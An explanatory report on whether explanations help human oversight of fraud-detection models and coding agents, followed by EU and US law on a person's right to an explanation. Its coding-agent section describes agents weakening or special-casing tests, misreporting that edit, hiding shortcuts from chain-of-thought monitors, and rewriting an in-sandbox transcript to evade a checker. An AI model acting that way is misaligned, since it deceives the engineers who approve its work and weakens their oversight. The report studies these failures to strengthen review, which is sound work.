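### Putting a price on each mistake

Accuracy counts a blocked customer and a missed fraud as equally bad, and a $5 payment as equal to a $5,000 one. For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes lose. If *v* is the value of a payment, then with the team's main cost estimates

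percent dollar regret = (Σ 0.8*v* over honest payments blocked + Σ 3*v* over frauds missed) / Σ 4*v* over all honest payments

An honest payment of $100 is worth $400 on this scale, because customers tend to return and the team valued their future business at three times the current sale. Blocking that payment costs $80, from a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale ($50) and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of future business ($30). Missing a $100 fraud costs $300, to cover the lost goods, the card companies' charges and penalties, and the further fraud that a lax shop attracts. The paper lists this last weight as −3, but the minus sign would turn every missed fraud into a gain in its formula, so the weight must mean a loss of three times the payment's value.

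Two analysts with the same accuracy can lose different amounts of money. In this example, each reviews ten payments of $100, eight honest and two fraudulent, and gets eight right, an accuracy of 80%. The possible revenue is 8 × $400 = $3,200. The first analyst blocks one honest payment and misses one fraud, losing $80 + $300 = $380, a regret of 11.9%. The second catches both frauds but blocks two honest payments, losing 2 × $80 = $160, a regret of 5%.

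Some of the weights are little more than guesses. The team chose the 50% figure because the data could not show how often a blocked customer pays another way. It then tried many other combinations of weights, setting the cost of a missed fraud at one to six times its value, and found no significant difference between the experiment's conditions under any of them. More fundamentally, the measure counts only the retailer's money. It includes the trouble a wrong refusal causes a customer only as a risk to future sales, so a benefits agency would need very different weights.

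### The second experiment: real fraud rate, escalation and placebos

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the same retailer, model, analysts and three explanation methods, but made the task more like the analysts' normal work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, the actual rate among payments that analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments.

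The team also added two placebo explanations. One showed inputs picked at random from those the model uses, and the other showed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. If real explanations help because of their content, analysts should do better with them than with either placebo.

| Information shown | Percent dollar regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Recall | Escalated |
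|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
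| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average decision time by 28 seconds and raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and both changes were significant. Regret hardly changed, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments but caught about the same share of frauds, and missed frauds cost more. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, higher than any accuracy in the table, but would have produced a regret of about 13% if all payments had the same value.

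The averages include an assumed 600 seconds of a senior analyst's time for each escalated payment. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The three analysts themselves became only about 6 seconds faster, from roughly 44 seconds per payment to 38.

Adding explanations to the score slowed the analysts down again, by 6 to 16 seconds. The delay was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME. The explanations did not measurably improve regret, accuracy or any other measure of correctness. Analysts did about as well with placebos as with real explanations, with regrets of 9.0% and 9.7% for the placebos and 9.7% to 11.6% for the real explanations.

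These results can't rule out that explanations made decisions worse. Recall fell from 49% with the score alone to around 39% with real explanations. A sample of 500 payments with 15% fraud contains about 75 frauds, so the drop amounts to roughly eight missed frauds. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but it would matter to a retailer if it was real.

### More confidence, no better decisions

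After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. LIME also produced the highest regret, although the difference from the others was not significant.

The analysts noticed that the placebos were poor. Their confidence fell back to about the level it had been with the score alone, and they rated the information lower than when they had only the data, even though the same data were still on the screen. But they did not escalate more payments, and their decisions were about as good as before.

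The analysts' answers about the explanations did not predict their performance in either experiment, so a developer who only asked which explanation they liked would have learned little. In the first experiment, the three analysts rated LIME significantly less helpful for deciding quickly than the other two methods. In the second, which asked different questions, LIME made the same analysts the most confident and got their highest ratings for the quality of the information.

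Interviews afterwards suggest why the analysts took longer. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result, while another read each one carefully and checked it against the data. The analysts wanted to know how often similar explanations had been right, and one asked for a screen that put the important details in one place.

### Why the two experiments disagree about the score

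Part of the answer is arithmetic. Accuracy depends on the fraud rate:

accuracy = (fraud rate × recall) + (honest rate × share of honest payments approved)

If the analysts in the first experiment had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate payments at a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. The headline finding that analysts decide best without the model's help would not have held. But accuracy would still have been lowest with the score, so the fraud rate cannot explain the whole disagreement.

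Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix also misled the analysts, who were used to seeing far less fraud. That fits the first experiment's figures, which imply that the analysts approved roughly three quarters of the payments even though half were fraudulent. But the mix explains low accuracy in general better than it explains why the analysts did worse with the score. A fall with a p-value of 0.08 on 200 payments may have been due to chance. The second experiment used more payments and a realistic mix, so it is better evidence of the score's effect.

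The two experiments' results on explanations are closer than they first appear. Jesus and colleagues' own tests in the earlier experiment found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that experiment as finding a significant gain from explanations.

### Three analysts at one retailer

The three analysts were the only staff available for this work, so they represent the retailer's own team well. Their results cannot show how novices would use explanations or whether another team would react differently. Because there were so few analysts, the researchers had to randomize payments rather than analysts.

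The order of the stages is a more serious problem. In both experiments the analysts worked first with the data, then with the score, then with explanations, so some of the speed that seems to come from the score may come from practice. In the second experiment, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations, which would make the placebos look harmless. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of 24 security analysts, avoided this by rotating the order of its four explanation styles so that each came first for some participants.

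The analysts also got no feedback during the second experiment, whereas in their normal work they hear about their mistakes and can learn which explanations to trust. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI included a condition in which participants learned whether they had been right. Finally, both experiments tested only feature attributions, and a counterfactual explanation or a readable model might work better for the same analysts.

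### Other experiments on explanations and decisions

Larger experiments with ordinary people have had similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people online to judge either whether someone had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. One group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short rule that explained it. On the income task, people who saw the prediction did better than those who didn't, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the groups did not differ significantly.

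*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments of this kind. Among 7,706 participants, adding explanations to an AI's prediction improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. That is about one percentage point of accuracy, if accuracy varies between people as much as it did in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest, so the true effect is probably smaller than 0.09. People who had AI support with explanations outperformed people who had no support by 0.52 standard deviations, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases.

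An average effect near zero can hide tasks where explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text but not classify sentiment. On the sentiment task, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people did not already have. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest something similar happens in fraud detection, where the model and the analysts seem to pick up the same signals, so telling an experienced analyst that the device is new adds nothing.

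*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a larger gain from an assistant that directs people to the relevant features of a computer-security alert. Accuracy was 65.4% without the assistant and 86.5% with it. But the published percentages are consistent with only 13 participants each judging four alerts per condition. If so, 7 of the 11 extra correct answers were on false alarms, which nobody had classified correctly without help. Accuracy was again 65.4% with a second version of the assistant, which participants always used last. The result is promising for false alarms, which make up most of a typical fraud team's queue, but it needs a much larger trial.

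### When a language model writes the explanation

A bar chart of attributions takes some training to read. Language models can turn one into a few plain sentences, but those sentences may be more persuasive than they should be. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and students' results. They showed 320 participants either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

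In a study by Marusich and colleagues, no style of explanation changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an analysis not planned in advance, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The team used a model that is now old, but they compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect very different results.

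*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a Singapore bank, already uses to look for money mules, customers whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model scores each customer, SHAP identifies the ten inputs that most affected the score, and a language model explains them in writing for three full-time analysts. In the first month, the analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old system of fixed rules. They said the written explanations made alerts easier to assess.

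The figures do not show that the explanations improved decisions, because a new detection model and written explanations replaced the old rules at the same time. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the explanations first, so an explanation that made a weak case sound convincing would have raised the 89% figure.

Before choosing a language model, the bank had evaluators score explanations from three models on 20 alerts. The model it chose averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Exaggerating the SHAP values, occasionally tenfold, was among the most common faults across the three. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the evaluation did not show how the explanations would read when the customer was innocent, which is when a persuasive explanation does most harm.

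Others besides OCBC have left this question open. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system for investigating card fraud. Its developers checked 500 investigations for the evidence recovered, logical consistency and computing use. The paper argues that evaluations of such systems should also measure whether the output helps analysts and whether it encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

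### The test a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who hears that explanations will help analysts catch the model's mistakes should ask for an experiment with the organisation's own analysts. It should use past cases with known outcomes that the analysts have not seen, at the real fraud rate, and with the option to escalate. Three conditions are enough:

1. the case data and the model's score
2. the same, with the proposed explanation
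3. the same, with a placebo that looks like the explanation but lists randomly chosen inputs

After some practice with feedback, each analyst should work under all three conditions, in an order that varies between analysts. The developer should record the losses and harm caused by mistakes, including harm to people wrongly refused, and the time taken, with escalations counted separately. Analysts' confidence is also worth recording, mainly to see whether it rises on wrong decisions.

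Ordinary cases may include few of the failures that matter most, so the developer should add some deliberately. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, did this in an online experiment that tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic. For a fraud model, the developer could enter the wrong age for some accounts, or use a version of the model that treats every foreign address as suspicious. If analysts with explanations do not catch more of these errors than analysts who see only the score, the explanations are not working as a safeguard.

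The experiment also needs about 380 frauds in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 49% to 39% at the usual 0.05 significance level. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, that requires roughly 2,500 payments per condition, five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues used. At 45 seconds per payment, analysts would need about 32 hours to review one condition, which is reasonable for a system that will judge millions of payments.

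If analysts decide no better with the explanation than with the score alone, the organisation should remove it from their screen, because it takes time to read and may create false confidence. Engineers can still use it to look for faults in the model. If analysts decide no better with the explanation than with the placebo, the developer should not present it as a reason to trust their decisions.

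## What can explain a coding agent's work

Feature attribution is designed for a single output, such as a fraud score. A coding agent produces a chain of actions instead. Write *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the actions, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the results that come back, such as the output of a test run. Given those results, the probability that the agent takes exactly this chain is

*p*(*a*₁ | instruction) × *p*(*a*₂ | instruction, *a*₁, *r*₁) × *p*(*a*₃ | instruction, *a*₁, *r*₁, *a*₂, *r*₂) × …

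Every action a coding agent takes depends on all the earlier ones. An engineer with access to the model could compute an attribution for a single step, and might learn that the agent edited a test file mainly because of an error message two steps before. But code the agent had written earlier caused that message, so the engineer would also have to explain why the agent wrote that code, and so on back to the original instruction.

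An approver who has to accept or refuse the agent's change wants to know why it took these steps and whether the result does what the engineer asked. Attribution says little about the steps. It says nothing about the result, because it describes the model, and whether the code works is a fact about the code. Four kinds of evidence are more useful:

- the action log, which lists the agent's commands and edits in order, with their results
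- the code difference, or diff, which lists the lines added and removed
- the agent's own account, which includes its plan, its reasoning text and its pull request description
- independent checks, such as tests that the agent cannot alter

### A bug fix that also weakens a test

Suppose a shop's software charges some customers twice because it resends the charge when the bank is slow to reply. An engineer writes a test that simulates a reply 90 seconds late and requires exactly one charge, then asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent makes the software ignore any repeat charge within 60 seconds. The test still fails, so the agent edits it to require *at least* one charge, and the test passes.

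| Evidence | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Action log | A failed test run ("expected 1 charge, got 2"), an edit to the test file, a successful test run |
| Code difference | A new 60-second check in the payment code, and "= 1" changed to "≥ 1" in the test |
| Pull request description | "Fixes duplicate charges when the bank responds slowly. All tests pass." |
| Independent check | The engineer's original test fails on the new code |

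Suppose a coding agent leaves in a bug that charges some customers twice, and changes a test's expected output so that the test passes. An approver who reads only the description of the change and sees a successful test run will merge it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies such edits as test-oracle tampering, in which the agent changes whatever decides if the code is correct.

The example is invented, but real agents do much the same. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other. In 9 of the 12 runs where the instructions did not forbid editing tests, the model changed a conflicting test and reported that it had finished. All nine reports mentioned the edit, but with descriptions such as "fixed a typo in the regression test", which a busy approver could easily accept without checking.

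### The action log

A good log records what the agent did and in what order. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) points out that ordinary security logs can show that a file changed or a program started, but people still have to work out why. Logs from Codex, the company's coding agent, therefore also include the user's instructions, approval decisions, the results of each tool call and network connections the system allowed or blocked.

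Even with a complete log, a reviewer can only infer the agent's reasons. In the double-charge example, the edit came straight after a failed test, which suggests that the agent made it to get the test to pass. But the same sequence would appear if the agent had been correcting a mistake in the engineer's test.

Ghosh's main experiments show how unreliable such inferences can be. They used programming tasks with visible tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180. Every cheat was a special case, meaning code written to fit the one faulty test rather than the task. The number of consecutive failed test runs separated cheats from other runs no better than chance. In 16 of 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case before running any test.

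How far a log can be trusted also depends on where it is stored. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh hid two actions from a simple checker by rewriting the transcript it relied on, which was stored inside the agent's sandbox. A signed log outside the sandbox still contained both actions. An agent could exploit this weakness, but Sonnet never touched its transcript in 40 trial runs.

### The code difference

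The diff is the best evidence of what will change in the codebase, because software computes it from the files. Anyone who reads the edited line of the test can see the problem, even if the description is wrong.

However, a diff shows changed lines with little context. The 60-second check looks sensible to someone who does not know that the bank can take 90 seconds to reply. A diff also leaves out what the agent did elsewhere, such as deleting rows from a database. Large diffs tire readers, so a one-character change to a test can go unnoticed among 800 lines of new code.

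Software can help with the reading, but fixed rules miss many cheats. Ghosh's rules, which checked for signs such as edited test files and values copied from the tests, caught 27 of the 55 cheats. They missed special cases that contained no copied value, such as code that returns zero when the input is zero. A language model that read the full record caught all 55. Each method also wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

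### Pull request descriptions

A description can give the purpose of a change, which the diff lacks, but it can also be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five agents had made to public projects. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the task. By this score, 1.7% of the descriptions were seriously mismatched with the code.

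The true share is uncertain. In a human-labelled sample of 600, the score flagged only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Correcting for both errors would give a share of roughly 2.4%, but the sample was not random.

The team also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that it had not made, and in 22.0% it failed to mention significant changes that it had made. The omissions seem more dangerous. An approver who looks for a promised change will notice that it is missing, but has little reason to look for one that the description never mentioned. Some of the pull requests that claimed missing changes were also probably just unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise people to check first that the diff is not empty.

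*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It compared the wording and meaning of agents' descriptions with their code changes and found that the two generally matched. Both results can be true, since a small share of bad descriptions hardly affects the overall match. But neither measure is well suited to finding a weakened test. The description in the double-charge example is on the right subject and mentions tests, and a test file did change, so it would probably score well on both.

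What an agent discloses may depend mostly on whether anyone asks. Ghosh ended each run by asking the agent to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The reports mentioned the special case for all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 cheats, largely because they wrote almost nothing while working.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the model

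Many models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is a faithful explanation of an agent's action if it mentions what actually influenced the model. Even when the reasoning seems to explain the action directly, its faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has a separate record of those influences.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by supplying a reason for a model's answer themselves. They asked the model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had very likely caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint, and usually it did not. The models they tested often argued for the answer as if they had worked it out.

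The method gives unusually good evidence about causes, but the evidence comes from short quiz questions, where a model can use a hint without much reasoning. On a long coding task, a model may have to write out more of its reasoning. The models tested are also old.

Training can make reasoning text less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

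| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that indicate shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown, but anyone who monitored only the model's words would have thought it had more than halved. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages.

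Newer models may also need their written reasoning less. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at shaping their reasoning text on request, and described this as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but together they indicated that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

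The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar changes when testing models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

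### Why reasoning text is still worth reading

The reasoning text still has some value. Ghosh cites earlier work on two kinds of cheating by coding agents. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of cases, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. Even at the end of Google's training run, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

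The value of the text depends on what it contains. If an agent writes that it will loosen a test because it cannot make the code pass, the approver has learned something important and can confirm it in the diff. Reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, and a calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes involve a shortcut and that honest reasoning never mentions one. If 11.2% of shortcuts are silent, the chance that a change with clean reasoning hides a shortcut is

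(0.05 × 0.112) / (0.05 × 0.112 + 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

If 36.4% are silent, the remaining risk is about 1.9%. Clean reasoning lowers the risk in both cases, but leaves three times as much in the second. An approver also cannot know which figure applies to the agent under review.

The trend may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried information about their final output. This made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. It is unclear whether developers of commercial coding agents will adopt such training.

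### What passing tests can and cannot establish

Tests don't depend on the agent's account of its work, and anyone can repeat them. A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result in the case tested, as long as the agent changed neither the test nor the conditions it ran under. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the tests passed only because the agent had made its own replacement for a missing package that the software needed. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it.

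Genuine tests can still cover too little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

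Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was for. That seems too broad, since some agents may have tried to make the features work together and failed. The distinction makes little difference to an approver, because in both cases the software passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

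Some requirements never appear in the tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives the example of a patch that correctly leaves certain fields out of a program's output, but breaks other software that expects the old format. Maintainers, the people who run a software project, would want the patch changed. In one study, maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches by 2024 and 2025 agents that had passed a benchmark's tests. They would have merged only about half, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected good human patches. The agents couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches may have been fixable.

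Merging is not proof of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research which found that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review, and a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. A vendor's claim that projects accept 80% of its agent's changes is therefore weak evidence that the changes are good.

### What a reviewer can require

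Before deployment, a reviewer can require evidence that would have exposed the weakened test, starting with complete logs stored where the agent cannot edit them. The logs should record the instruction, the model version, every tool call with its result, and each approval. The reviewer should also ask whether the vendor supplies the reasoning text. Some vendors do not by default, which is why Ghosh's records contain none.

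Organisations should make an agent's runs reproducible by saving the starting code, the environment and the recorded actions, so that someone else can rebuild the result and repeat the checks. Giving the agent the same instruction again is not enough, because language models usually generate text partly at random and may produce different code. In one study, Ghosh recomputed all 1,275 verdicts from the saved evidence and got the same results. The checks should include the original tests and some that the agent has never seen.

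Along with the agent's own summary, approvers need one that software generates from the log and the diff. It should list every test the agent edited, deleted or skipped, every package it added, and every check that failed during the work. For the double-charge fix, the top line would show that the agent loosened one test and that the original version of that test still fails. Automated code review can add another check, but *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating a clean result as a guarantee.

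Two more requirements take almost no effort to add. The agent should have to write a final report covering anything the user ought to know, because Ghosh's agents disclosed so much only when asked. Its standing instructions should also forbid special-casing tests. In Ghosh's experiment, a one-sentence ban cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, with no measurable loss on the tasks it could solve honestly.

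## What a person who is refused or accused must be told

An attribution can give a reviewer enough information about how the model works and still be useless to a customer whose account the model has blocked. She needs to know what the bank believes about her, so that she can correct any mistakes, and how to get the block lifted.

### One blocked account, three explanations

Suppose a customer sells her car for €2,400. Forty minutes after the money arrives, she uses a new phone to send €2,300 to a dealer for another car. The bank's model for detecting money mules scores her activity at 0.93, and the bank blocks any account that scores above 0.90. One of the model's inputs is wrong. She has been a customer for six years, but the bank recently moved her account to a new system, which recorded it as newly opened.

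| Version | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Attributions | Base score 0.05; account age +0.38; time before onward payment +0.28; device +0.14; other inputs +0.08 |
| Reason codes | R07 account age; R12 rapid movement of funds; R03 device |
| Counterfactual | "We would not have blocked your account if it had been open for at least 90 days." |

The attributions are correct, and might lead a developer to check the age field. Like the reason codes, they show the customer that the age of her account counted against her, but not what age the bank has on file. The counterfactual lets her spot the mistake at once, because she knows how long she has had the account. But it also shows anyone who recruits money mules that they should wait 90 days before using a new account.

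A fourth version would state the fact the bank relied on: "Our records show that you opened this account on 3 November." She could see that the date is wrong, and a criminal reading the same letter would not learn the 90-day limit.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A recital mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law may authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about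 the logic involved".

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a bank to avoid these duties by buying its scores from another company. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, it held that an agency's automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The case was about credit, but the reasoning seems to cover a vendor's fraud score too. It also weakens the argument that a decision is not automated if an employee formally made it.

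The court dealt with the content of an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated check found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to Recent developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The press release on the judgment, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives these main points:

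- The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.
- It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual.
- An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. National law cannot rule out access to trade secrets as a general matter.

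Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even if a person makes the final decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems, if they significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, she is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right is subject to exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

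It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The July 2026 amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* shows that the amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it already applies. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems classified through Annex III. A benefits agency would be unwise to count on the later date.

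### Notices after a credit refusal in the United States

American law requires less detail, but the lender must notify the customer without being asked. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page containing the regulation and its official comments, rules out "you failed to reach the required score" as a reason. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to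 help the applicant.

The comments allow a lender to choose the reasons in more than one way, and the method can change which reasons the applicant is given. The lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
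| Income | 10 | 20 (gap 10) | 22 (gap 12) |
| Length of residence | 12 | 15 (gap 3) | 27 (gap 15) |

Both methods comply, but the first puts income at the top of the notice and the second puts length of residence. The first is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to be accepted next time, because it compares her with people who were barely accepted.

The comments also cover a case like the review band in fraud detection. If a score falls in a grey area and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's assessment.

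Two CFPB circulars had applied these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders to tick a reason on a sample form only if it accurately described why they had refused credit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, and NCLC, a consumer law centre, notes that the bureau did not dispute their content or conclusions. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The withdrawal gives lenders little relief, because they must still give accurate and specific reasons under Regulation B and its comments, which did not change.

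### Which duties reach fraud detection

Most American fraud blocks fall outside Regulation B. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives the example of a lender refusing a card payment because the circumstances suggest fraud, such as heavy use of the card in a short time. This refusal is not adverse action, so the lender doesn't have to send a notice under the regulation. The rule's text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, makes an exception if the refusal amounts to closing the account or worsening its terms.

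Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* describes a consent order against a lender whose staff had invented other reasons for refusing credit applications they suspected of fraud. Regulation B does not cover ordinary bank accounts, as BankersOnline's *Reg B ECOA proposal adverse action notice* points out, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act can require a notice if a bank relied on a credit score.

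| Case | Duty to explain |
|---|---|
| EU bank's model blocks an account by itself | GDPR, if the effect is significant. Article 86 does not apply, because bank fraud models are not on the high-risk list. |
| EU benefits agency's model flags a claim and an official refuses it | Article 86, once it applies. GDPR Article 22 too, if the official relies heavily on the flag. |
| US lender refuses a card payment as suspicious | None under Regulation B |
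| US lender refuses a credit application as suspicious | Specific, accurate reasons under Regulation B |
| US bank freezes a current account | None under Regulation B; possibly a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act |

The car seller would therefore have a much stronger claim to an explanation in Vienna than in Chicago. Even in Vienna, the explanation might come too late, because an organisation normally has a month to answer a GDPR request and her rent may be due on Friday.

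### What fraud teams have reason to keep secret

Regulators often recommend counterfactuals for ordinary customers. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, that a technical explanation may not help an average consumer. As a better alternative, they give the example of telling a borrower that the lender would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

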